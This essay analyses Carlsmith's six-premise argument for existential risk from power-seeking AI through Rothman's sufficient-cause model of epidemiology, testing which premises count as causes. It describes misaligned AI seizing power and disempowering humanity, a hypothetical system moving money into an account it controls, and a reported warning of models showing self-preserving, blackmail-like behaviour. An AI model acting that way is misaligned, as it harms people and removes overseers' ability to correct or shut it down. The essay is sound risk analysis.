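# The premises of the power-seeking AI argument as component causes

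## The six-premise argument and the sufficient-cause model

According to the power-seeking AI argument, advanced AI systems could take control of the future from humans, permanently and against their will. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) laid out the argument as six premises and gave each one a probability. The premises lead from building capable AI agents to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

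The sufficient-cause model comes from epidemiology, where Kenneth Rothman introduced it in 1976 to show how several conditions can together produce a case of disease that none of them would produce alone. Epidemiologists draw such a set of conditions as a pie, with one slice per condition.

The argument and the model both break a single bad outcome into a handful of conditions that must all hold. The similarity may be superficial, though, because Carlsmith wrote his premises to estimate a probability rather than to list causes.

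### Carlsmith's argument

The premises reflect a worry about how useful power is. Money, computing capacity and influence over people help an agent reach almost any goal, so an AI system that plans well and understands its own situation would have a reason to gather them whether or not anyone wanted it to. A melted reactor is hard to clean up, but a system of this kind would also resist efforts to undo the damage.

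Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour "misaligned" when it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. If a trading program loses money because it misjudged a share price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, since it was trying to do what its designers wanted. Power-seeking is misaligned when problems with a system's objectives lead it to try to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend.

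The argument concerns only what he calls APS systems, after three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world to whoever does them very well. Scientific research, hacking, persuasion and military strategy are among his examples.
- *Agentic planning*: the system has objectives, uses a model of the world to plan how to reach them, and carries the plans out.
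- *Strategic awareness*: the model it plans with is good enough to show, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is a planner in this sense, but it models only the game and so lacks strategic awareness. Writing an excellent business plan on request makes a language model a planner only if it writes the plan to promote some objective of its own. An APS system can be a combination of smaller programs, none of which has all the properties by itself.

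Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold for APS systems below "human-level AI" and superintelligence. He says he leaned towards a threshold necessary for danger over one sufficient for it, and that he has yet to hear of a good threshold that is both. Some APS systems might therefore pose little threat, even in large numbers.

Every premise carries the date 2070. He chose it because he and many of his readers should expect to live long enough to see the claims confirmed or falsified. The main reasoning does not depend on the systems arriving within any particular period. In plain words, the premises are that by 2070:

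1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would stay free of misaligned power-seeking after deployment than to build ones that would not, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed APS systems will run into situations where they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, doing more than $1 trillion of damage between them (in 2021 dollars).
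5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, taken together, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Premise 3 compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks. A system meets the premise's standard for success if it never engages in misaligned power-seeking in the situations it will actually encounter, whatever it might do in others. The premise includes the clause about attractiveness because difficulty alone would not be alarming, and the danger arises when an unsafe system still looks worth using. Carlsmith observes that if engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, people would not fly, and there would be few crashes.

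In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) calls this "a leading formulation" of the argument, though he thinks the usual support for it is too weak. He names the premises Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. He also removes the conditions and treats the premises as free-standing claims, which suits his purpose but changes what a probability assigned to any of them would mean.

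In the original, each premise after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones. Take premise 5. The number that Carlsmith attaches to it is not his probability that AI systems will disempower humanity by 2070. It is his probability that they will do so in a future where people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to, where safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, and where misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. The six numbers then multiply together:

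P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1–3) × P(5 | 1–4) × P(6 | 1–5)

The vertical bar means "given that". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any six statements, whether or not the things they describe are causally connected.

Deployment, the point where a system leaves the laboratory and gains real-world influence, has a long chapter in the report but no premise of its own. It falls within premises 3 and 4. Premise 3 concerns how systems would behave *if* deployed and how tempting it would be to deploy them, so it could be true even if every APS system stayed in a test environment. Premise 4 is about systems already at work in the world, so people must first have released a system, or a system must have escaped unaided. (Carlsmith words premise 2 as incentives to "build and deploy" in his introduction, but only to "build" in the chapter where he assigns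 the probabilities.) Correction, the human effort to notice misaligned power-seeking and stop it, also has a chapter but no premise, and its failure is mostly included in premise 5.

Gaps like these would be a flaw in a list of causes, but they don't harm an estimate as long as the estimator keeps the hidden events in mind. Carlsmith says only that his six premises represent his main uncertainties in "chunks" that feel roughly right to him, and he does not treat the number six as special. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so a longer list tends to lower the product. As a partial check, he reworked the argument with three premises, dropping the one about incentives and combining the last three into one, and got about the same figure.

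In April 2021, that figure was about 5%. Carlsmith called it subjective and unstable, and when he used pessimistic and optimistic probabilities for the six premises, the product ranged from roughly 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not revise the probabilities of the individual premises in the text.

He also regards the product as a lower bound, even for power-seeking catastrophes before 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen with one of the premises false. Someone might build and deploy dangerous APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. A system that doesn't meet the APS definition might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for cases like these.

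Carlsmith's latest known estimate is less specific. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he explains his move from the grant-maker where he wrote the report to the company that develops the Claude models. Speaking for himself, he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. He gives no date and does not derive the estimate from the six premises, so it is best read as a sign of how worried he was in November 2025, not as a new result of the 2021 argument.

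### Rothman's model

Most people would say that flipping the switch causes a light to come on. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use this example to show that the everyday notion of a cause leaves out other conditions the effect depends on. Flipping the switch does nothing if a storm has brought down the power lines or the bulb has burned out. People call the switch the cause because it is usually the last condition to be met, and they overlook the wiring because it has been in place for years.

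Rothman and Greenland call the whole mechanism a *sufficient cause*, which is a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the outcome. "Minimal" means that if any member is removed, the rest no longer produce the outcome. Each member is a *component cause*. It must come before the outcome, and without it, if other conditions stayed the same, the outcome would not have happened when it did, though it might have happened later. The sufficient cause is complete when the disease begins. Rothman and Greenland define that moment as the earliest stage of the disease process, which may be long before anybody notices a symptom.

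Their invented figures for head and neck cancer show how two pies can share a slice. Among people who neither smoke nor drink alcohol, there is 1 case per 100,000 person-years (a person-year is one person observed for one year). There are 3 among people who only drink, 4 among people who only smoke, and 12 among people who do both. Suppose smoking and drinking cause all of these differences. Smoking without drinking adds 3 cases, so some mechanism must require smoking but not alcohol. Drinking without smoking adds 2. If smoking and alcohol only worked separately, people who do both should have 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 cases. They have 12, and the simplest explanation for the other 6 is a mechanism that needs smoking and alcohol together.

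Rothman and Greenland do not draw the pies for this example, but two of them would look like this:

| Pie | Slices |
|---|---|
| A | smoking, alcohol, unknown remainder |
| B | smoking, a different unknown remainder |

The last slice in each row is there because the named ones are not enough to cause this cancer. Very few people who smoke and drink develop it in any given year, so those who do must have had something else as well, perhaps a genetic susceptibility or an earlier exposure. Epidemiologists group whatever is missing into a single slice, the *unknown remainder*, and label it U. According to Rothman and Greenland, most, and sometimes all, of the components of a biological effect's causes are unknown.

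Smoking is in both of these pies, but it is not a *necessary cause* of the cancer, because people who have never smoked also get it, through pies that don't include smoking. A necessary cause has to appear in every pie for the outcome. Yellow shanks, a trait of certain fowl, has two necessary causes, the right genes and a diet of yellow corn. Rothman and Greenland imagine a farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees yellow legs in only one of them, and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, gives some of the birds white corn, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. The mechanism is the same on both farms, but each farmer identifies only the component that varied among his own birds. The apparent strength of a cause is therefore a poor guide to whether it belongs in the pie.

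Component causes need not act at the same time, or even be events. In another of their examples, a person suffers a head injury that permanently upsets his balance, and many years later he slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice are components of one sufficient cause despite the years between them. The lack of a handrail may be another component, since an absence can also be a component cause.

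The slices also don't divide responsibility for an outcome among the components. If the people who smoke and drink had never smoked, their rate would fall from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they had never drunk alcohol, it would fall from 12 to 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. Epidemiologists call such a share an *attributable fraction*, the part of the risk that would disappear if one component were removed. These two fractions add up to well over 100% because a case that needed both smoking and alcohol counts once under each.

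The philosopher John Mackie had arrived at a very similar idea in the 1960s. His example is a house that burns down after an electrical short circuit sets fire to flammable material nearby. We say the short circuit caused the fire, even though short circuits often do no harm and houses burn down without them. Mackie called such a cause an *INUS condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Here the sufficient condition is a set made up of the short circuit, the flammable material and whatever else the fire required, such as oxygen and the absence of a sprinkler. The short circuit was insufficient by itself, since it would not have started a fire with nothing flammable nearby. It was a necessary part of the set, because the flammable material would not have caught fire without it. The set was unnecessary, because lightning or an arsonist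 could have burned the same house. It was sufficient because, with all of its conditions in place, the house was certain to burn.

Mackie's sufficient condition corresponds to Rothman's pie, and an INUS condition to a slice of it, though not exactly. An INUS condition belongs to one of several possible sufficient sets, whereas a component cause may belong to the only pie there is. In Mackie's formula, "necessary" means that the particular set would not be sufficient without this part, which is true of every component cause. The word could be misread to mean that the outcome cannot happen without this part, which is true only of a necessary cause.

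### One pie or not

The six premises can be seen as slices of a causal pie. Carlsmith needs all of them for his conclusion, as a pie needs all its slices. He also allows that a catastrophe could happen with one of them false, much as an epidemiologist allows that a disease has other sufficient causes. A reader's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, uses causal language too, describing the premises as "enabling steps" towards catastrophe.

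But a conclusion can depend on a premise that doesn't correspond to a cause of the outcome. Suppose a doctor estimates a smoker's chance of dying of throat cancer by multiplying the chance that he develops a tumour by the chance that the tumour then kills him. The calculation is valid, but "the tumour kills him" doesn't belong in the pie as a slice next to smoking, because it is the death the pie is supposed to explain.

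The six premises fill one pie only if each describes something that comes before the catastrophe and without which, other things staying the same, the catastrophe would not have happened. Together with the unknown remaining causes, they must also be enough to bring it about.

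## Telling a component cause from a stage or a piece of evidence

Carlsmith's conclusion follows from premises 5 and 6 alone. If misaligned power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity by 2070, and such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, then an existential catastrophe happens by 2070, regardless of the incentives or how hard it was to build safe systems.

Premises 1 and 4 come along with premise 5. Carlsmith words premise 5 as a claim about "this power-seeking", meaning the power-seeking in premise 4, so it cannot be true unless premise 4 is. Premise 4 needs deployed APS systems, and nobody can deploy a system that nobody is able to build, so premise 1 has to hold too. Premises 2 and 3 do not follow. Curiosity could take the place of strong incentives, as Carlsmith allows, and somebody could carelessly release a dangerous system when a safe one would have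 been easy to make. Allowing for such futures gives

P(5 and 6) = P(all six) + P(5 and 6, with 2 or 3 false)

The last term is part of why the six-premise product is a lower bound. But the two-premise argument helps little with estimation, because finding the unconditional probability of premise 5 still requires thinking about incentives and alignment.

VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Causation and Directed Acyclic Graphs*, supply the vocabulary for this. They call a set of events a *sufficient conjunction* for an outcome if the outcome holds whenever all the members do, and a *minimal* one if no smaller selection of the members would be enough. The six premises are a sufficient conjunction for Carlsmith's conclusion but not a minimal one. Premises 5 and 6 are minimal, at least if premise 6 says only what such a disempowerment *would* amount to. (If it also says that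 the disempowerment happens, it entails the conclusion without any help.)

This sounds like Rothman's definition of a sufficient cause, but a conjunction can be sufficient for something without causing it. VanderWeele and Robins imagine a sound that occurs when and only when somebody blows a particular whistle. The sound is sufficient for the whistle to have been blown, but it did not cause the blowing. An insurer might similarly conclude that a house is a total loss from two premises: every room burned, and the policy counts a house as a total loss if every room has burned. The argument is valid and needs both premises, but it contains nothing about how the fire started.

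### Why entailment is no guide

One might be able to sort the premises by checking whether the outcome entails them. If it entails a premise, that premise may just be part of the outcome and not a cause of it.

Entailment doesn't distinguish a stage of an outcome from a component cause, because an outcome can entail both. "The whole house burned" entails "the kitchen burned", and the kitchen fire is a stage of the outcome. It also entails "oxygen was present", and oxygen is a component cause. The same is true of any necessary cause, because the outcome never happens without it. The kitchen fire follows by logic alone and the oxygen only with some chemistry, but that difference depends on how the outcome is described. If the outcome is "the whole house burned in air containing oxygen", both follow by logic, though oxygen plays the same role in the fire.

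Sufficiency doesn't identify the causes either, once the pie has a slice for the unknown remainder. Take a single yes-or-no factor, such as a short circuit, and sort houses by what would happen to them with and without it. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, gives the four possible types for patients:

- *Doomed*: the outcome occurs with or without the factor.
- *Causal*: the outcome occurs only with the factor.
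- *Preventive*: the outcome occurs only without the factor.
- *Immune*: the outcome does not occur either way.

Now let U be "this is a house of the causal type". A short circuit together with U is certain to burn the house down, because U was defined to make it certain. VanderWeele and Robins prove more generally that when an outcome and its direct causes are all yes-or-no variables, there are additional variables that combine with the direct causes to form minimal sufficient causes. They add that some of these variables may be logical constructs on which no intervention is conceivable. Adding U therefore makes a list of real causes sufficient by definition, and it is harder to determine which items belong on the list.

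Four tests help answer that question. To see how they work, suppose a power surge runs down a street and a street lamp flickers. In the kitchen of a nearby house, an old cable with cracked insulation short-circuits, and the sparks set fire to a curtain. The house has no sprinkler. The fire spreads from the kitchen to the hall and then upstairs, and the house burns down.

### Distinctness

A component cause must be distinct from the outcome, so it can't be part of the outcome or a rule about what the outcome is called.

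A counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something else had been different, can be true without describing a cause. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this point in 1973, in reply to David Lewis's recent proposal to define causation in terms of counterfactuals. In one of Kim's examples, someone who had not written the letter "r" twice in a row would not have written "Larry", but writing the two letters is part of writing the name and does not cause it. In another, a man becomes an uncle when his sister gives birth. He would not be an uncle without the birth, yet no causal process has to travel from the hospital to him. Given that she is his sister, the birth is what his becoming an uncle consists in.

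Lewis answered by restricting causal dependence to distinct events, which rules out causal dependence between an event and its own parts. Theories that aren't counterfactual can include this requirement too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Mackie, whose theory is based on regularities, with the view that causation holds "between distinct existences".

The kitchen fire fails this test. Without it, the *whole* house would not have burned, but only because the kitchen is part of the house. The insurer's definition of a total loss also fails, because a differently worded policy could change what the damage is called but not the damage itself.

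Whether something is a stage depends on where the outcome begins and ends. The kitchen fire is a stage of the house fire, but it is a cause of the later fire in the upstairs bedroom. We therefore need to define the outcome before testing anything against it. Rothman and Greenland's definition of onset settles this for a disease, but a catastrophe has no agreed onset. Two people could disagree about whether an event is a cause or a stage simply because they date the start of the catastrophe differently.

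### Removal

If someone had taken the curtain down that afternoon and changed nothing else, the sparks would have hit bare plaster and gone out, so the curtain passes the removal test. The colour of the front door fails it, because the fire would have spread the same way whatever colour the door was.

A factor is a component cause if removing it stops one particular route to the outcome, even if another route would still produce the outcome. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) describes a component as a non-redundant contribution to completing one causal mechanism. Suppose an arsonist is hiding in the garden, ready to burn the house down at midnight if it is still standing. The curtain is still a component cause of the electrical fire, because removing it stops that fire even though it does not save the house. According to *Causal inference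 based on counterfactuals*, leaving out one factor from a minimally sufficient set means that the outcome is no longer present, but that is true only if nothing else would produce it.

We can apply the test to a route only if we know what the route is. VanderWeele and Robins illustrate this with two poisons. One causes death by heart failure and the other by respiratory failure, but a person who takes both dies of nervous system failure because the poisons interact. Both poisons are necessary for that mechanism, but a person who took only one would still die from that poison's usual effect.

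A complete record of who would die under every combination of the two poisons would show that either poison is enough to kill, but not that there are three mechanisms. VanderWeele and Robins conclude that identifying the real mechanisms requires knowledge of the subject, in this case of how the poisons work. We don't even have a record of deaths for a catastrophe that has never happened. A judgement that some premise is indispensable to the route therefore rests on a story about how the catastrophe would unfold, and can be no more reliable than that story.

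### Screening off

The cracked cable was a cause of the fire. If the owner had replaced it, the short circuit would not have happened and the family would still have their house. It is less clear whether the cable should count as a separate component cause alongside the short circuit.

Suppose the only thing the cable did was to short-circuit. Once it is settled that a short circuit of that kind took place, next to that curtain, it makes no further difference whether the cable was old or new. The short circuit *screens off* the cable from the fire:

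P(fire | short circuit, old cable, rest) = P(fire | short circuit, new cable, rest)

Here "rest" means the other members of the set. A candidate passes the test only if it still makes a difference when the rest are in place. The curtain passes because a short circuit leads to a different outcome with a curtain than without one. The cable fails because it is an upstream cause, which acts by making a component more likely to be present.

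The old cable would count as a component cause again if the sparks had caught on its cloth wrapping instead of the curtain. Its age would then have mattered twice, first in producing the short circuit and then in feeding the flame, because a modern cable with the same short circuit and no cloth would not have burned. So a factor that comes early in the story is merely upstream only if *all* of its influence passes through some other member of the set.

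### Intervention

On streets like this one, surges make lamps flicker and also make old cables short-circuit, so a fire is more likely on an evening when the lamp flickers. But making the lamp flicker by jiggling its switch doesn't put any house in danger.

Mackie discussed a well-known case of this kind in 1974. At five o'clock, hooters sound at factories in Manchester and London, and a moment later the London workers stop work. If the hooters run on accurate clocks and never sound at any other time, then whenever the Manchester hooters sound under suitable background conditions, the London workers stop work. The Manchester hooters also seem to be a non-redundant part of this set of conditions, because the background conditions hold all afternoon but the Londoners stop work only at five. The Manchester hooters therefore appear to satisfy Mackie's own definition of an INUS condition, though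 nobody thinks they cause the Londoners to stop work.

If someone sounds the Manchester hooters by hand at three o'clock, people in London keep working, which shows that the hooters don't cause them to stop. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference between evidence and cause. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y when we *learn* that X holds, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone *sets* X from outside. Setting X disconnects it from whatever normally brings it about, such as the clock in the hooter case, but leaves everything else as it was. The two probabilities can differ greatly. A component cause must still be linked to the outcome when it is set from outside. A factor that loses this link is at most an evidential condition, which raises the estimate without helping to produce the outcome.

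Purely evidential links can also come from looking only at cases where the outcome happened. Among houses that have burned down, learning that there was no short circuit makes arson more likely, because something else must have started the fire. This does not mean that preventing short circuits causes arson.

The hooters are a problem for *regularity theories*, which start from the idea that a cause is regularly followed by its effect (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation*, 2021). However, Baumgartner argues in *Regularity Theories Reassessed* that most of the objections raised since Mackie's book target strikingly oversimplified versions of the theory. Here, a defender could insist on adding the London hooters to the list. The Manchester hooters would then be redundant, and a strict enough minimality requirement would remove them.

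That reply works if the list of candidates is complete. Someone who had never heard of the London hooters would have no reason to remove the Manchester hooters from it. Lists of conditions for a future catastrophe are certainly incomplete, so it is safer to ask what would happen if someone intervened to change the factor.

The intervention test also guards against a misuse of the removal test. Removing a factor properly means changing it while keeping its causes in place. To remove the lamp's flicker, one keeps the surge and disconnects the lamp, and the house still burns. Simply picturing an evening without the flicker can mislead, because such an evening usually has no surge either, so the house survives and the flicker looks necessary for the fire. The same care is needed with a premise about the future. A world in which nobody has an incentive to build APS systems, for instance, probably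 differs from ours in many other ways, and some of those differences could themselves change the outcome.

### Factors that act through a later one

Many epidemiologists would object that screening off is too strict. Rothman and Greenland count the head injury as a component cause of the broken hip, although it acts through the man's poor balance. They even count inherited traits among the causes of death by lightning, since such traits can influence whether a person is outdoors in a storm or takes shelter. They admit that this argument may seem stretched, but they defend the point behind it. Both examples fit Rothman's original definition from 1976. *Educational note*, a short paper on types of causes, quotes it as saying that a cause "initiates or permits" a "sequence of events resulting in an effect", and such a sequence includes early events as well as late ones.

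Counting the head injury as a cause makes sense for someone who wants to prevent broken hips, because preventing the injury would have prevented the fall as surely as spreading salt on the ice.

Putting the injury and the poor balance in the same pie as separate slices causes the problem. Rothman and Greenland's definition of a cause holds the other conditions fixed. If the man's poor balance is one of those conditions, removing the injury changes nothing, so its slice is redundant. The pie can include either the injury or the poor balance, but not both, unless the injury also contributed to the fracture in another way, perhaps by weakening his eyesight.

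Suzuki describes how epidemiologists who study *mediation*, the way one factor acts through another, keep both factors without the redundancy. They draw two sets of pies, one for the intermediate factor and one for the final outcome. In the house fire, the old cable and the surge belong in a pie for the short circuit. The short circuit then belongs in a pie for the fire, along with the curtain.

The old cable may also appear in the pies for the fire, if it affects the fire other than through the short circuit. In general, nine types of pie are possible for the final outcome, because each of the two factors can be required to be present, required to be absent, or not required at all. Suzuki reduces these to four by assuming that the absence of a factor is never required, which means that an old cable never prevents a fire. Each pie below also includes unknown components.

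| Named slices in the pie for the fire | How the house might burn |
|---|---|
| neither | Lightning strikes the roof. |
| old cable | The cable overheats and ignites a beam without short-circuiting. |
| short circuit | Sparks ignite the curtain. |
| old cable and short circuit | Sparks ignite the cable's own cloth wrapping. |

The short circuit screens off the old cable if the cable can contribute to the fire only through the pie whose single named slice is the short circuit. If the cable can also contribute through either of the pies that name it, it is a component cause of the fire in its own right.

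Suzuki separates the *presence* of a path through the intermediate factor from its *operation*. The path is present in a house where an old cable would cause a short circuit and a short circuit would cause a fire. It operates only if the fire actually starts that way. Two thought experiments show the difference, for a house that would have had neither a short circuit nor a fire with a new cable:

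1. Leave the old cable in place but prevent the short circuit. If the house now survives, the path through the short circuit must have operated, because the cable had no other way of burning the house down.
2. Install a new cable, but produce by hand the short circuit that the old one would have caused. If the house burns, the path was present. It may still not have operated in the real house, where the old cable could have overheated and started the fire without help from the short circuit.

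Mediation researchers call the difference measured in the first experiment the *total indirect effect* and the difference in the second the *pure indirect effect*. Suzuki recommends giving priority to the total indirect effect for this reason. In these terms, a convincing account of how one condition *could* lead to a catastrophe through another is an argument that this path is present, but a different path might be the one that operates.

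VanderWeele and Robins reach a similar arrangement with a *causal graph*, a diagram with a point for each factor and an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects. On their definition, each component of an outcome's sufficient causes must be the presence or absence of one of its direct causes on the graph. If the arrows run from old cable to short circuit to fire, the cable is not a component of the fire's sufficient causes because no arrow runs directly from it to the fire.

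But which causes are direct depends on how detailed the graph is. VanderWeele and Robins allow an intermediate factor to be left out and replaced by its own causes. If the graph leaves out the short circuit, an arrow runs directly from the old cable to the fire, so the cable is a component cause. Rothman and Greenland can list the head injury for the same reason. On a coarser graph that omits the man's balance, the injury is a direct cause of the fracture.

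VanderWeele and Robins do not allow removing a factor that is a common cause of two others still on the graph. If we removed the surge, nothing on the graph would explain why the flickering lamp and the short circuit occur together, and we might draw an arrow from one to the other, which is the same mistake as in the hooters example.

Changing how much detail a graph includes can therefore turn an upstream cause into a component, or the reverse. It cannot make a flickering lamp either kind of cause, because no correct graph has an arrow from the lamp to the fire. It also cannot make the kitchen fire a component as long as the outcome is still the burning of the whole house.

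Carlsmith's list of premises provides a reasonable level of detail, although he drew no causal graph. If a premise contributes to the catastrophe only by making a later premise more likely to be true, the earlier premise counts as an upstream cause, and the two should not have separate slices in one pie.

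## Feasibility and incentives to build

Premises 1 and 2 are both causally distant from the catastrophe, because the ability to build APS systems and a strong incentive to build them do no harm until somebody builds one. If everyone knew how to make APS systems but nobody did, there would be no misaligned power-seeking, because there would be no systems to do it.

### Feasibility

Premise 1 passes three of the four tests. The feasibility of APS systems is distinct from the catastrophe, since one could hold without the other. The premise also passes the removal test, because if training an APS system needed more electricity than the world can generate, such systems could not lead to catastrophe. The link holds under intervention too, since if somebody published a cheap and complete recipe for building an APS system, some people would follow it and the risk would rise.

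The premise fails the screening-off test. Suppose an earthquake destroys the factories that make advanced chips a week after an APS system starts running. Nobody can build a second system, but the first is as capable as before. If the route to catastrophe needs only that system, the loss of feasibility doesn't make catastrophe less likely.

Some routes may need many APS systems. Carlsmith expects that once a few actors can build them, more and more will be able to unless somebody works to prevent it, and that some of these actors will be careless. The cheaper the systems are, the faster this happens. But cost still affects the outcome through the systems people build, so we can word the slice in the pie as "enough APS systems exist, controlled by the kinds of actors this route requires". Feasibility then adds nothing to the pie and counts as an upstream cause, like the old cable in the house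 fire.

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) arranges the argument more like a list of component causes. She groups its early steps as "preconditions", including the claims that some AI systems will be highly capable, will pursue goals consistently over long periods, and will be aware that they are AI systems. These claims are about systems that exist, not about what people could build. Her breakdown has no entry for incentives.

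"By 2070" sets the period that Carlsmith's estimate covers, and he notes that a later date would raise his numbers. The date is not itself a cause, since a catastrophe in 2071 could happen for the same reasons as one in 2069. The length of time between the first APS systems and very powerful ones can be a cause, whichever year it begins, because researchers have longer to learn from early failures if the gap is ten years than if it is two.

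### Three reasons to expect APS systems

People might be able to build APS systems but have little reason to. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require a planner that understands power, and perhaps most valuable work doesn't either. Companies might also prefer specialised programs because they are safer. Carlsmith gave premise 2 a probability of 80%, and his doubt came mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are less useful than they look.

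Carlsmith has three reasons for expecting APS systems anyway, and he puts the most weight on their usefulness. Selling a product, running a series of experiments or winning a war involves choosing actions for what they will lead to, often with little room for trial and error. An agent that can't do this is of limited help. Dividing the work among simpler programs doesn't necessarily avoid creating such a planner. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates the job of its chief executive with four programs: one predicts the effect of a plan on long-term earnings, one generates plans that score well, one predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and one splits the plan into tasks. Together they form a strategic planner that pursues higher earnings, even though no single program has that goal.

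He is cautious about this argument because people have often wrongly predicted that a machine would need the same abilities as a human to do the same task.

His second reason is that the available techniques may make it most efficient to train one general system with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each task, even when the task doesn't require planning. Developers also have trouble preventing a system trained on huge amounts of internet text from learning about its own situation.

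Thirdly, planning might appear as a by-product. A developer who optimises a system only to predict text could end up with one that plans internally, because planning helps it predict. The developer might not be able to tell that this had happened.

Carlsmith counts the second and third reasons as incentives because he uses the word in an unusually broad sense. In his example, people pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material for making them. In his sense, there are then incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay more for fire-resistant ones.

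Premise 2 combines a demand with a fact about manufacturing, which complicates the intervention test. We can remove the incentive to make flammable tables by causing a slump in demand for tables, which leaves people with fewer tables, or by inventing a cheap fire-resistant wood, which leaves them with as many tables as before, none of them flammable. The AI counterparts are a fall in demand for automated work and a cheap way to automate it without APS systems. Persuading customers that they don't want AI agents might achieve neither, if planning is a by-product of something they still want. P(catastrophe | do(no strong incentives)) has no definite value until we specify how the incentives were removed.

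### Incentives and deployment

Either of these changes would make APS systems rarer, so incentives pass the intervention test. Incentives are also distinct from the catastrophe, and they pass the removal test for any route to catastrophe in which somebody builds the system for gain and would not have built it otherwise.

Strong incentives are not a necessary cause, since systems could be built out of curiosity, as in Carlsmith's example. The premise requires *strong* incentives, and Carlsmith has in mind ones that act on many developers at once, so the curiosity of a few researchers in a single laboratory does not satisfy it. Curiosity may still count as an incentive, since Carlsmith lists the thrill of scientific progress among the benefits that could draw a developer towards deploying a system, along with profit, power, prestige and keeping up with a competitor.

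The obvious way for incentives to contribute is by making it likelier that people build APS systems and then deploy them. They also make an unsafe system look more worth deploying, which is why Carlsmith lowers the probability of alignment difficulty slightly in his three-premise version, which leaves incentives out. If this were their only influence, deployment would screen them off:

P(catastrophe | deployed, strong incentives, rest) = P(catastrophe | deployed, weak incentives, rest)

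We can test whether the two sides are equal by comparing the same misaligned system in two worlds. In one, a research group has released it out of curiosity and nobody pays for it. In the other, a company sells it to thousands of businesses that depend on it, and three rivals sell something similar. In both worlds, the system moves money into an account that it controls, and somebody notices. The research group switches it off that afternoon, with some embarrassment. The company would lose billions by switching it off, and its customers would go to the rivals, whose systems may be no safer. The company therefore has a strong reason to patch the visible fault and keep the system running.

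The system, its objectives and the warning are the same in both worlds, but correction is less likely in the second. Incentives therefore have a second path to the outcome, which doesn't go through deployment.

In his chapter on correction, Carlsmith doubts that early, visible failures would be enough to prompt an adequate response from the world. He thinks every reasonably cautious developer might at some point know that certain highly capable systems are prone to seek power, and people would keep using them anyway. Making a system safe can take time and reduce its capability, so a developer who accepts these losses falls behind one who doesn't. The careful developer may then accept more risk to keep up, which pressures the others to do the same. These losses also handicap people who use safe AI systems to defend against unsafe ones.

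He compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote, partly because emitters don't bear most of the harm they cause. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since the harm from a misaligned system could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source.

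Strong incentives can also favour correction, because a company with large sales can lose many of them after a visible disaster. Drug companies gain a great deal by being first to market, but they haven't abandoned safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. After two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft, Boeing faced direct costs of about $20 billion and lost tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Whether the second path makes catastrophe more or less likely thus depends on who bears the losses when a system misbehaves, and on whether they bear them soon enough to change their behaviour. Carlsmith's worry seems most justified for failures that do little harm to the developer and a great deal to everyone else.

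If incentives affect the outcome only through deployment and the failure of correction, a pie that contains both doesn't need a slice for incentives. But incentives still belong on the causal graph, because they are a common cause of both factors, and VanderWeele and Robins require the graph to include any common cause of two factors on it.

Ignoring a common cause can distort an estimate considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong and weak incentives are equally likely:

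| Incentives | Chance of deployment | Chance that correction would fail | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| weak | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| average | 50% | 30% | 21% |

The combined probability is 21%, because the futures in which people deploy the system are mostly those in which they would struggle to withdraw it. Multiplying the two averages, 50% and 30%, would ignore incentives and give only 15%.

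### The two premises in late 2026

In 2021 Carlsmith gave premise 1 a probability of 65%. In 2023 one of the AI researchers Hadshar interviewed suspected that the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking.

Much of the more recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which published a prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. According to the news report *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), the company warned investors that its models could exhibit "self-preserving behaviors", including some "resembling blackmail". This bears on strategic awareness. Carlsmith's rough standard is that a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. An AI system that blackmails someone to protect itself seems to have at least some of that understanding. However, companies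 list anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, so a warning that models "could" behave this way is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

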